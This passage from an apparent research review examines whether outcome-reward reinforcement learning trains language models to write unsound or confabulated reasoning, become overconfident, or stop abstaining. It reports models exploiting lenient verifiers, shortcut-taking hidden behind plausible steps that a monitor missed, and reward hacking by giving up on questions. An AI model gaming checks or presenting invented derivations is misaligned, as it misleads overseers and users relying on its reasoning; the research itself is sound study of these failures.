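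The original model produced lucky successes before any reinforcement learning. In one problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, it assumed that the rhombus was a square and still reached the right answer. With enough attempts per problem on AIME, the original model caught up with the trained model when only answers counted, but the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024 when the reasoning also had to be sound.

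Since a language model judged the reasoning, training might have made the text more convincing without making it more correct. A second test by Wen and colleagues makes this less likely. They fine-tuned copies of the original model on reasoning text from different stages of the run. Copies trained on later text did better on AIME, and a copy trained on the finished model's text came close to that model's accuracy. Training on later text gave better results even when the judge had found errors in it, so reasoning that fails a strict check can still contain a good deal that is useful.

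Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on solutions to school mathematics problems, after inserting errors such as a wrong operator or a forgotten step into 10% to 100% of the solutions. The model solved 13.8% of test problems within two attempts when every solution was corrupted, compared with 43.6% when all were clean. GRPO with an outcome reward then raised both figures to about 60%. In a third of the corrupted datasets, the researchers had pasted the correct answer after the false reasoning. These examples resemble lucky successes, and GRPO restored accuracy in models fine-tuned on them too.

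"Restores reasoning" in the title refers to accuracy. Misra and colleagues scored only final answers, so the recovered model may still write false steps before right answers. The problems were also within the model's reach, since at the start it already solved 22% of them on the first attempt.

### Whether the text drives the answer

Correct steps may still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, developed two measures to test for this. For the measure they call causal importance, they cut the reasoning text off after its first k tokens and make the model answer at once. They record p(k), the probability that it now gives to the answer it reached after the full text of T tokens. The score is

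causal importance = average of JS(p(k), p(T)) over k = 1, …, T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means the model had practically settled on its answer before it reasoned. A moderately low score is harder to interpret, because a model that works out the answer early and spends the rest of the text checking it would also score lower.

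The other measure, sufficiency, is whether a reader could get the answer from the text alone. The researchers delete the answer from the text and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The text scores 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient, because a text can pass with steps missing.

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and small computations, in a separate run for each task. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

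On many of the other tasks, the model didn't need to reason. The researchers trained another copy to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this copy did slightly better, by about 5 points on average. On the remaining tasks, reasoning raised scores by about 18 points. Where the model didn't need to reason, its reasoning text often shrank to a vague plan or a restatement of the task. A Llama model trained on a number puzzle eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions, before giving its answer. Such text is useless to a reader, but it is hardly an invented justification.

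For eight tasks on which causal importance and sufficiency had both ended near zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on worked examples from a stronger one before reinforcement learning. With 64 or more examples, causal importance then reached about 0.4 and sufficiency reached 0.65 or higher. Accuracy ended between roughly 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples, against about 30% without any. The outcome reward seems to have strengthened a mediocre shortcut because the model seldom or never sampled the better method. Adding either measure to the reward raised both without lowering accuracy, but it did not reliably help the model find more right answers on tasks with near-zero accuracy.

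There were few such tasks, because the researchers had picked ones on which the model started out neither perfect nor consistently at zero. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* found that training raised scores on two combinatorial problems, scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence, but often by reinforcing superficial heuristics.

### How the findings fit together

The choice of tasks explains much of the apparent conflict between Yu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues. A competition problem usually requires intermediate steps, but a small model can learn to rotate a matrix or count bits without writing any. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Model size probably matters too. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with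 low causal importance and sufficiency on most of the puzzle tasks, whereas sufficiency generally rose in a model with 7 billion.

The studies also measure different properties, and a model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning is unsound. Yu and colleagues print one attempt from the MATH run as an example of clearer reasoning after training. The problem asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. That region is a square whose diagonals are both 3 units long, so its area is 4.5. The model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. The attempt reached the right answer by luck, in a run where both measures rose.

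Judges also differ in strictness. The annotators in the miracle-step study counted dividing by x without checking that it was nonzero as a fault, even in otherwise correct solutions, and Gemini was stricter still, rejecting 17% of the solutions they accepted. The figures after training are still fairly close. About 38% of right answers had unsound reasoning in the outcome-trained model of Mang and colleagues, and about 30% did on the median mastered question in the run by Wen and colleagues. Unsound reasoning is therefore still common in right answers after outcome training, but the only before-and-after measurement suggests that it was more common before.

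### Rewards that carry no information

Random rewards appear to improve some models, which suggests that rewarding luck is not harmful in itself. *Spurious Rewards* reports that GRPO with randomly assigned rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing.

Random rewards should leave a model's habits unchanged on average, but GRPO clips each update, limiting how far it can move a token's probability, for example to within 20% of its previous value. Under that limit, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. The paper attributes the gains to this clipping, which can strengthen whatever the model already does often. In the Qwen models, one such habit was reasoning in Python-like code without running it. The share of solutions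 written this way rose from 65% to over 90%, and in these models such solutions tend to have better answers. The habit matters for confabulation because any output the model gives for code it hasn't run is either its own calculation or an invention.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that memorization explains the gains. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. The researchers then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic that it could not have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and inverted rewards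 quickly reduced the model's ability.

This matters for the other experiments because Mang, Wen, Yu and their colleagues all mainly used Qwen models. If those models have memorized many benchmark answers, they may reach right answers through bad reasoning more often than other models would.

Random rewards are also unlikely to help on tasks beyond reach. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several surprising claims, including that rewards need not be accurate. Many of the effects appeared only when the model could already solve the tasks given multiple attempts. On harder tasks, the methods based on these claims taught the model little, while standard reinforcement learning still worked.

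### Checkers that accept wrong work

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must state a rule that separates the two groups, such as that eastbound trains have a red car. A checker that tests the rule only on the trains in the puzzle will also accept a list of the eastbound trains. A stricter checker renames the trains first, so a list fails but a real rule still works.

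The researchers trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. Under the lenient checker, a gap between the lenient and strict scores opened midway through training and kept widening, while under the strict checker it stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the lenient reward caused the listing.

Among released models, the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, sometimes submitted lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. Across all the models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 lists on the ten easier levels of the puzzles and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a rule that named individual cars instead of a property. This comes close to confabulation because it presents a list of cases as a discovered pattern. But the researchers measured the effect of difficulty on finished models, so the result does not show that training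 on harder puzzles caused this habit.

Ordinary software tests have unintended gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two sets of tests for the same 250 short Python tasks. The original set has about three tests per task and accepts some wrong programs, while the stricter set has about a hundred per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each set, for 400 steps each time, and scored the resulting models on new tasks using the stricter tests.

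The lenient tests did little measurable harm. Models trained on them finished 0.2 percentage points behind, and a preplanned analysis ruled out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Yet the lenient tests had rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the stricter tests, and about 48% of these programs contained real bugs. The share of such rewards did not grow during training, and the model had made the same errors before training. Two other model families gave broadly similar results.

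The results probably differ from those on the train puzzles because listing the trains works on every puzzle, so each success reinforces the same trick. The holes in the Python tests differ from task to task. In the most common category of error that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no single method to reinforce. Zhang makes no claims about larger models or much longer runs.

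A flawed environment can also train a model to write reasoning that isn't how it reached its answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, trained small Qwen models on problems whose question number gave away the answer, or with a checker that also accepted any multiple of 5. When the trained models took the shortcut, they typically became confident of their answer early and then wrote plausible steps toward it. A GPT-4o monitor that read only the text did not reliably spot these cases. This matches the worry about confabulation, but it arose because a shortcut worked dependably, not because successes were rare.

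### Wrong answer keys

When the answer key is wrong, only unsound attempts that match the mistake earn a reward, and GRPO makes sound attempts in the same group less likely. If the mistake is common, the model may match it often and learn it as a method.

Tasks with wrong answer keys collect among those that look too hard. Suppose 2% of the keys in a dataset are wrong and the model almost never matches them, and that it also almost always fails 10% of the tasks with correct keys. Then about 17% of the tasks with a near-zero pass rate have a wrong key. If the model improves until it almost always fails only 2% of the correctly keyed tasks, that share rises to about half. A developer who keeps the remaining problems in the pool for a stronger model will therefore have a growing proportion of faulty ones, and a rare success on one of them may mean only that the model has matched the error.

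In the contamination study, Wu and colleagues tested an extreme version of this case by replacing correct keys with wrong answers that the model itself had favored. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose, presumably for the same reasons as with random rewards, while Llama gained little or got worse. A real dataset would mix a few wrong keys with many correct ones, which might limit the damage. The experiment can't show whether they would, and it measured accuracy rather than the soundness of the reasoning.

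### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only the pass rate while measuring whether the reasoning is sound. Wen and colleagues trained on easy and hard questions together. Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained on artificial arithmetic problems of different lengths, but their measure counts sound solutions, so it doesn't show whether lucky solutions became a larger share of the right answers.

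Their arithmetic problems would be a good starting point, because a program can check every step. Researchers could sort the problems by the model's pass rate into bands around 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and train a separate copy on each band. They would have to replace problems as each copy improved, or the hard bands would soon become easy. Answers should have the same format and range in every band, so that the chance of a lucky guess is the same. Each copy should also receive the same number of rewarded attempts, since otherwise the copy with the hardest problems would learn less. At a pass rate of 0.1%, 10,000 successes require about ten million attempts, which is practical only with a very small model.

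All copies would take the same test before and during training to measure how many of their right answers had sound reasoning. Two more copies in each band would help isolate the effect of luck. One would be rewarded only for sound successes, and the other would receive random rewards as rare as the real ones. Each would need several runs because drift pushes different runs in different directions. If rewarding rare successes trains unsound reasoning, soundness should fall consistently in the hardest bands, but not in the copies rewarded only for sound successes. If drift is the main effect, results in the hardest bands should instead scatter widely around an average that hardly changes.

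## Experiments on confidence and abstention

Unsound reasoning behind an answer does less damage if the model warns the reader that it is unsure. A plain outcome reward doesn't encourage such warnings, because it gives no credit for abstaining and ignores stated confidence.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers ask the model to state a confidence with each answer and then compare these figures with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

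ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The Brier score looks at each answer separately. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Zero is the best score on both measures. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets three right, and it states 50% on the other five and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 and 10 points, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. For the Brier score, the three right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, the two wrong ones contribute 0.81 each, and the five answers at 50% contribute 0.25 each. The total is 2.90, and dividing by the ten questions gives a score of 0.29.

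If the model had stated 50% confidence on all ten questions, its ECE would be zero, because it got half of them right. But a reader couldn't use those confidences to tell which half. Researchers therefore often add a third measure, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so an AUROC of 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative.

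The ECE also depends on accuracy. A model that always reports 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate. If training raises its accuracy from 40% to 60%, its ECE falls from 0.6 to 0.4, even though its reported confidence hasn't changed.

### Stated confidence before and after training

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a variant of GRPO in two separate runs, one on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA and one on 15,000 mathematics problems. Each HotpotQA question requires combining facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers had removed neither, one or both of them. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the newer Qwen3-8B with GRPO for about 120 steps on competition problems.

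The table shows each model before and after training with a plain outcome reward. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin and is slightly higher otherwise.

| Training and test | Accuracy | ECE | Approximate stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: HotpotQA, same kind of question | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 93% → 100% |
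| HotpotQA, six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 93% → 100% |
| Mathematics, same kind of problem | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 95% → 99% |
| Mathematics, five other datasets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 93% → 100% |
| Ma and colleagues: mathematics, five benchmarks | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 90% → 95% |

The models were already very overconfident before reinforcement learning, and afterwards they stated even higher confidence on all tasks. On the kind of task they had trained on, accuracy rose by more than confidence did, so the calibration error (ECE) fell. On other tasks accuracy rose less, and the ECE got worse. The common claim that RLVR damages calibration is therefore true of stated confidence only outside the training domain. Within the training domain, however, confidence became less informative about which answers were correct. The AUROC fell from 0.54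 to 0.50 on HotpotQA and from 0.61 to 0.53 in the Qwen3 run.

Even the damage to calibration outside the training domain may partly reflect a difference in prompts. The researchers instructed the original Qwen2.5 model to analyze its confidence. They didn't give the outcome-trained model this instruction, and instead appended a sentence that forced it to finish with a number. When they prompted the trained model to reason about its uncertainty, its ECE on the six other datasets was 0.39, almost the same as the original model's 0.40.

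Ma and colleagues nevertheless report that training made overconfidence worse. Their main evidence is the probability that the model assigns to its own tokens, not the confidence it states. On AIME 2024, this probability rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 across the five benchmarks for token probabilities. For stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363. Under their printed formula, the measure could never exceed the ECE, but the final value for token probabilities is well above the corresponding ECE of 0.248, so they presumably averaged over the overconfident bins alone.

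Token probabilities, which readers of the answer never see, rise when training makes a model's attempts more alike. Ma and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable because the policy with the highest reward puts all its probability on a single correct text. But a policy that spreads its probability over several correct texts gets the same reward, so their proof shows that concentrating on one text is among the best solutions and leaves open whether training must lead to it.

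### Abstention before and after training

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* counts how many factual questions a model leaves unanswered. It computes expected calibration error (ECE) only on questions that all the compared models attempted, and the number of these questions differs between the three families.

| Model | Questions left unanswered | ECE |
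|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 0.598 |
| The same size, fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1 | 102 | 0.692 |
| The same size, with reinforcement learning | 103 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 0.591 |
| The same size, fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 0.640 |
| The same size, with reinforcement learning | 63 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 0.317 |

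The paper attributes the increase in attempts to RLVR. In the Qwen models, however, nearly all of the increase already appears in the versions trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text. R1 rarely abstains, so these models could have learned to do the same without being rewarded for guesses. Their accuracy on the shared questions hardly changed. The change from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 fits the claim about reinforcement learning better, but calibration improved, and accuracy on the shared questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6%. R1's training also included supervised stages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

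Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, isolated the effect of reinforcement finetuning on refusals. They trained four Qwen and Llama models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems and tested them on questions that have no answer. Each question came with an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three test sets, and nine of the twelve final rates were 2% or lower. The rates had little room to fall, though, because the models' average refusal rates before training were between zero and about 20%.

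In one of their examples, the outcome-trained model came close to confabulation by supplying a missing premise itself and presenting the result as a derivation. In the original problem, someone erases one number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1. The rest average 35 7/17, and the erased number is 7. The researchers deleted the condition that the list starts at 1, which leaves many possible answers. The model assumed that there were 18 numbers, calculated correctly from there and gave 37 as the only solution.

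All the training problems had answers, so the models were never rewarded for answering an unanswerable one. Their habit of answering carried over from solvable problems to unanswerable ones, as the theory of spreading habits predicts. These experiments therefore show that outcome rewards suppress abstention, but they don't show that this requires rare successes.

### Training on questions outside the model's knowledge

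Two experiments from 2024 are the most relevant here, because their training data included questions the model could not answer. Both used models that are now old.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained Llama 2 7B with PPO on multiple-choice and trivia questions. They ranked the questions from familiar to unfamiliar by how poorly the original model did on them. A right answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. Abstaining scored −3 in one run and 0 in the other. As questions became less familiar, the model penalized for abstaining guessed more often, while the other model abstained more often.

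Under the first rule, as with a plain outcome reward, a guess never scores worse than abstaining. Under the second, an answer with a chance c of being right scores 5c − 3 points on average, so abstaining is better when c is below 60%. Kang and colleagues propose that when a model can't learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, it learns the response that scores best across all of them and gives that response to new unfamiliar questions.

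These runs changed the reward for every question, so they can't show that the unfamiliar ones were responsible. A companion experiment with supervised fine-tuning does show this. The researchers trained one copy of the model on trivia with the true answers. For a second copy, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and for a third, they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on questions chosen at random. The first copy answered unfamiliar test questions wrongly, and the second abstained on them. The third abstained about equally often whether or not it knew the answer. The difference between the second and third copies must come from which questions had the "I don't know" labels.

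This is good evidence that training on questions beyond a model's knowledge affects how it responds to other such questions. But the answers were single letters or short phrases, so the experiment measured guessing, not invented justifications. Kang and colleagues also didn't run the reinforcement learning without the unfamiliar questions, which would have shown whether dropping them preserves abstention.

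Reward models showed the same pattern. If every unfamiliar example in its training data was a correct answer, the reward model later scored unfamiliar answers as correct. A language model trained against that reward model could earn rewards for inventing facts. In tests with biographies and plot summaries, overestimated rewards did more harm than underestimated ones.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions. They classed a fact as unknown if the model got it wrong in all 170 attempts, which makes it a task beyond the model's reach. But fine-tuning shows the model the right answer every time, so it doesn't reward lucky guesses. When half the training facts were unknown, the model learned those slowly, and its accuracy on new questions fell from 43.0% at its best point to 38.8%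 once it had learned them all. When all the training facts were unknown, its accuracy on facts it had reliably known before fell to 55.8%.

Relabeling the unknown facts with "I don't know" removed the decline in accuracy. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell to 36% of all questions, from 43% without the relabeling, but wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

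Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a habit of answering without knowledge, since accuracy also fell on kinds of facts that were absent from the training data. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reported evidence of another cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the decline on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and the smallest model lost about 15 points on known facts. They then taught that model made-up facts about invented entities, some with plausible names, such as a city called Bergadena, and others with random identifiers. The plausible names caused more forgetting as their number grew, while even a million facts about random identifiers caused almost none. A general habit of answering without knowledge should have done similar damage in both cases.

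New facts seem to overwrite similar old ones. When Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy, the model learned nearly as many new facts and lost only about 2 points on old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier research that found a related effect, where newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

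The experiment doesn't completely rule out a habit of answering freely, because a model could learn to do so only when a question contains a random identifier. Still, what these studies call hallucination is mostly forgetting. RLVR trains the model only on answers it has written itself, so the decline that Gekhman and colleagues found is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding rare successes. Kang and colleagues' result on abstention doesn't depend on forgetting, and later experiments with other rewards support it.

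### Rewarding accurate confidence

If a different reward removes the overconfidence without lowering accuracy, then the overconfidence was not a necessary price of better answers. Damani and colleagues tested this by having the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 and subtracting its squared error from the outcome reward:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

For an answer whose chance of being right is p, the average reward works out to

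p² − (q − p)²

The second term vanishes when the model states its true chance, so honesty is always best. What remains is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. At a 1% chance of success, the possible rewards are:

| Response | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with 100% confidence | 1 | −1 | −0.98 |
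| Answer with 1% confidence | 0.0199 | −0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Abstain with 0% confidence | – | 0 | 0 |

A plain outcome reward would average 0.01 for either a bluff or an honest guess. Under the calibration reward, bluffing is by far the worst choice, and an honest guess scores almost the same as abstaining.

The rule also changes how strongly training reinforces lucky successes. A right answer scores 2q more than a wrong one with the same confidence. In a group of 64 attempts that all state 1%, a lone success has an advantage of about 0.02, compared with 0.98 under a plain reward. The advantage stays this small only without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Damani and colleagues left out. With the division, the lone success would get a weight of 7.9 again, because dividing by the spread cancels the reduction in the gap between right and wrong answers. Groups in which every attempt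 fails also become useful, since attempts that stated less confidence now score higher than the others, so training on hopeless tasks can teach the model to express doubt.

On HotpotQA, the model trained with the calibration reward had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, while the model trained with the plain outcome reward had an ECE of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%. In mathematics, the ECEs were 0.10 and 0.26, with almost equal accuracy. On other datasets, models trained with the calibration reward had ECEs between 0.21 and 0.25, still large but about half those of the outcome-trained models. Prompting the outcome-trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

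The models' expected calibration error (ECE) was similar or larger before reinforcement learning began, so the plain reward rule left their overconfidence in place but did not originally cause it.

### The cost on hard questions

Accuracy did not hold up equally well on every benchmark. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the same calibration reward, its average accuracy was 56.5%, close to the outcome-trained model's 57.4%. The calibration-trained model did slightly better on the three easier mathematics benchmarks but worse on AIME 2024, where it scored 32.8% rather than 40.0%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that is a difference of about two problems. But in programming, too, the calibration reward lowered accuracy more on the harder benchmark, by about 5 points on one version of LiveCodeBench compared with about 1 point on HumanEval+.

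A possible reason, based on the formula, is that the calibration reward gives little weight to rare successes, whether lucky or sound, so the model may learn less from the hard tasks it is starting to solve. If training raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%, a plain reward increases by 0.01 on average, but p² increases by only 0.0003.

Ma and colleagues avoid this by applying the plain outcome reward to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The resulting model had an ECE of 0.128 and an accuracy of 60.8%, at least as good as with plain GRPO. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) found no consistent loss of accuracy on Qwen3-8B even with the combined reward. Compared with the plain reward, it raised accuracy by 5 points in medical diagnosis and lowered it by 2 points on both incomplete HotpotQA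 questions and programming tasks.

A badly weighted calibration term does more harm. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) compared many such terms, mostly on Qwen2.5-3B. If the squared error counts double, the average reward for an honest answer with probability p of success is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. At a 1% chance of success the average is about −0.01, so the model does better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which gets a reward of zero. A logarithmic penalty has the same effect below about 65%.

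| Reward, on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain outcome reward | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Squared error counted once | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared error counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Accuracy fell most, in percentage points, on medium questions. On DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems, both bad rules reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty.

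Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking, since the model gives up on questions it could sometimes answer. But some of the lost accuracy comes from responses such as "Unknown" with zero confidence, which count as wrong. For someone worried about confabulation, that is a useful response when the model has a 1% chance of answering correctly. The problem is the threshold, because the rule also rewards the model for giving up when its chance is 40%. This supports the finding from Kang and colleagues on a newer model: once the reward for failing honestly exceeds the reward for guessing, the model often stops guessing.

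### Rewarding abstention

Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded models for refusing to answer them. Qwen2.5-7B then refused 81% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, though three models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of only 40 competition problems. The smallest model hardly ever refused with this mixture and needed 30% unanswerable problems to learn to do so. It may have refused too rarely during training for the reward to reinforce refusal.

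This rule still gives nothing for abstaining on a problem that has an answer, however hard it is. But it can encourage abstention on hard problems if the model can't distinguish them from unanswerable ones. Suppose a problem has a 10% chance of being unanswerable, and the model would solve it 1% of the time if it has an answer. Refusing then earns 0.10 on average and answering earns 0.009, so the model should refuse. If the model can recognize that the problem has an answer, it should still guess, because refusing would earn nothing.

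The improvement also carried over to factual questions, where the refusal rate of two models rose above 90%. But Shi and colleagues tested only unanswerable factual questions, so the models may have learned to refuse factual questions in general. The blogger kalomaze, in *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, ran into this problem while training Qwen3-8B to stop describing researchers who don't exist. In the first attempts, the model also began to deny knowledge of real people. Kalomaze fixed this by balancing real and invented people in the training data and rewarding scores near a target range instead of ever higher ones.

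### Whether the difficulty of the training tasks matters

Several of these studies sort their test questions by difficulty. In the Qwen3 run by Ma and colleagues, the ECE of stated confidence fell during training from 0.115 to 0.105 on MATH-500, the easiest benchmark, and from 0.665 to 0.593 on AIME 2025, the hardest. The model was far more overconfident on hard problems both before and after training. It nearly always stated high confidence, so its ECE on each test mainly reflected how often it failed.

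None of the reinforcement learning studies varied the difficulty of the training tasks while holding the reward fixed. Damani and colleagues chose mathematics problems that another model solved between 0% and 70% of the time and trained on the whole range together. Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of unknown facts, but in supervised fine-tuning, where every training example includes the right answer.

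The theory gives some reason to doubt that the hardest tasks cause most of the loss of abstention, because the advantage of guessing over abstaining grows with the pass rate, even after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A repeat of the experiment by Shi and colleagues could test this by training one copy of the model only on problems it already solves at least half the time and another only on problems it almost always fails. If refusals fell just as far in the first copy, removing tasks beyond the model's reach would not protect abstention.

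## Experiments on training from a model's own explanations

A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on a task it fails on every attempt. STaR adds a step called rationalization, in which the model sees the right answer and explains it. This lets the model learn from such tasks, but from explanations written to fit an answer it didn't find.

### STaR with and without rationalization

Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. In each round they kept only the explanations and rationalizations that ended in the right answer. They tried the method on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

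| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers without explanations | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

Rationalizations made up a small part of the data. In the final CommonsenseQA round, the model solved 78.2% of the training questions unaided, and rationalizations added another 8.5%, about two in five of the questions it had failed. On GSM8K they added only 0.5%, so that run barely tests rationalization.

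The gain from rationalization was clearer on addition problems. After one round with it, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Without it, the model mostly had to master sums of one length before it could learn longer ones. Wrong working in a sum nearly always produces a wrong total, so checking the total also checks most of the working, though less reliably when the model has seen the answer.

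Commonsense questions lack this protection. A blind guess is right 20% of the time, and picking the option most similar to the question raises that to about 30%. One question was where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run home. The model's explanation was that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer was a tree. Zelikman and colleagues warn that tasks with a high chance of guessing right, such as yes-or-no questions, yield many poor explanations, and they left filtering these out as an open problem. Crowdworkers ranked the trained model's explanations above the original model's, but the comparison covered only questions that both had answered correctly, and the trained model had been trained without rationalization.

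Instead of giving hints, the researchers also tried sampling more attempts, with more randomness, until one succeeded. This substantially raised the chance of a right answer with wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working degenerated into nonsense and the model stopped improving. Models trained this way were consistently worse than models trained without rationalization. The finding comes from one small, old model, and the paper gives no figures for it. Still, the experiment is close to the situation behind the original worry, because the extra successes came from problems that the model usually failed.

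### What changes when the model sees the answer

STaR has no negative examples. This matters less than one might expect for explanations the model wrote unaided, because a habit that doesn't affect success is about as common in the successful attempts as in all attempts. The same reasoning doesn't apply to rationalizations, which the model didn't write unaided.

Suppose a model nearly always fails to split 8,051 into two factors. After seeing the answer, 83 × 97, it might write any of three explanations, all of which STaR would keep. It might notice that both numbers are 7 away from 90 and write 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7). This derivation is sound, and the method works on some other numbers too. It might instead just multiply 83 by 97, which proves the answer but gives no way of finding it. Or it might write that it tried the primes in turn and that 83 was the first to divide 8,051.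 The claim about 83 is true, but the model never ran the search, so this is confabulation.

Suppose the invented search appears in 2% of unaided attempts and in half of the rationalizations. Under GRPO, it would become more common only if attempts containing it succeeded more often than the others. Fine-tuning on the rationalizations pushes its share toward 50% whether or not it helps, because this training doesn't use failed attempts containing the same sentence to lower that share.

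Zelikman and colleagues defend rationalization as a better way to search for explanations. Write x for the question, y for the right answer and r for an explanation. The explanations that fit the answer then have the distribution

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) × p(y | x, r) ÷ p(y | x)

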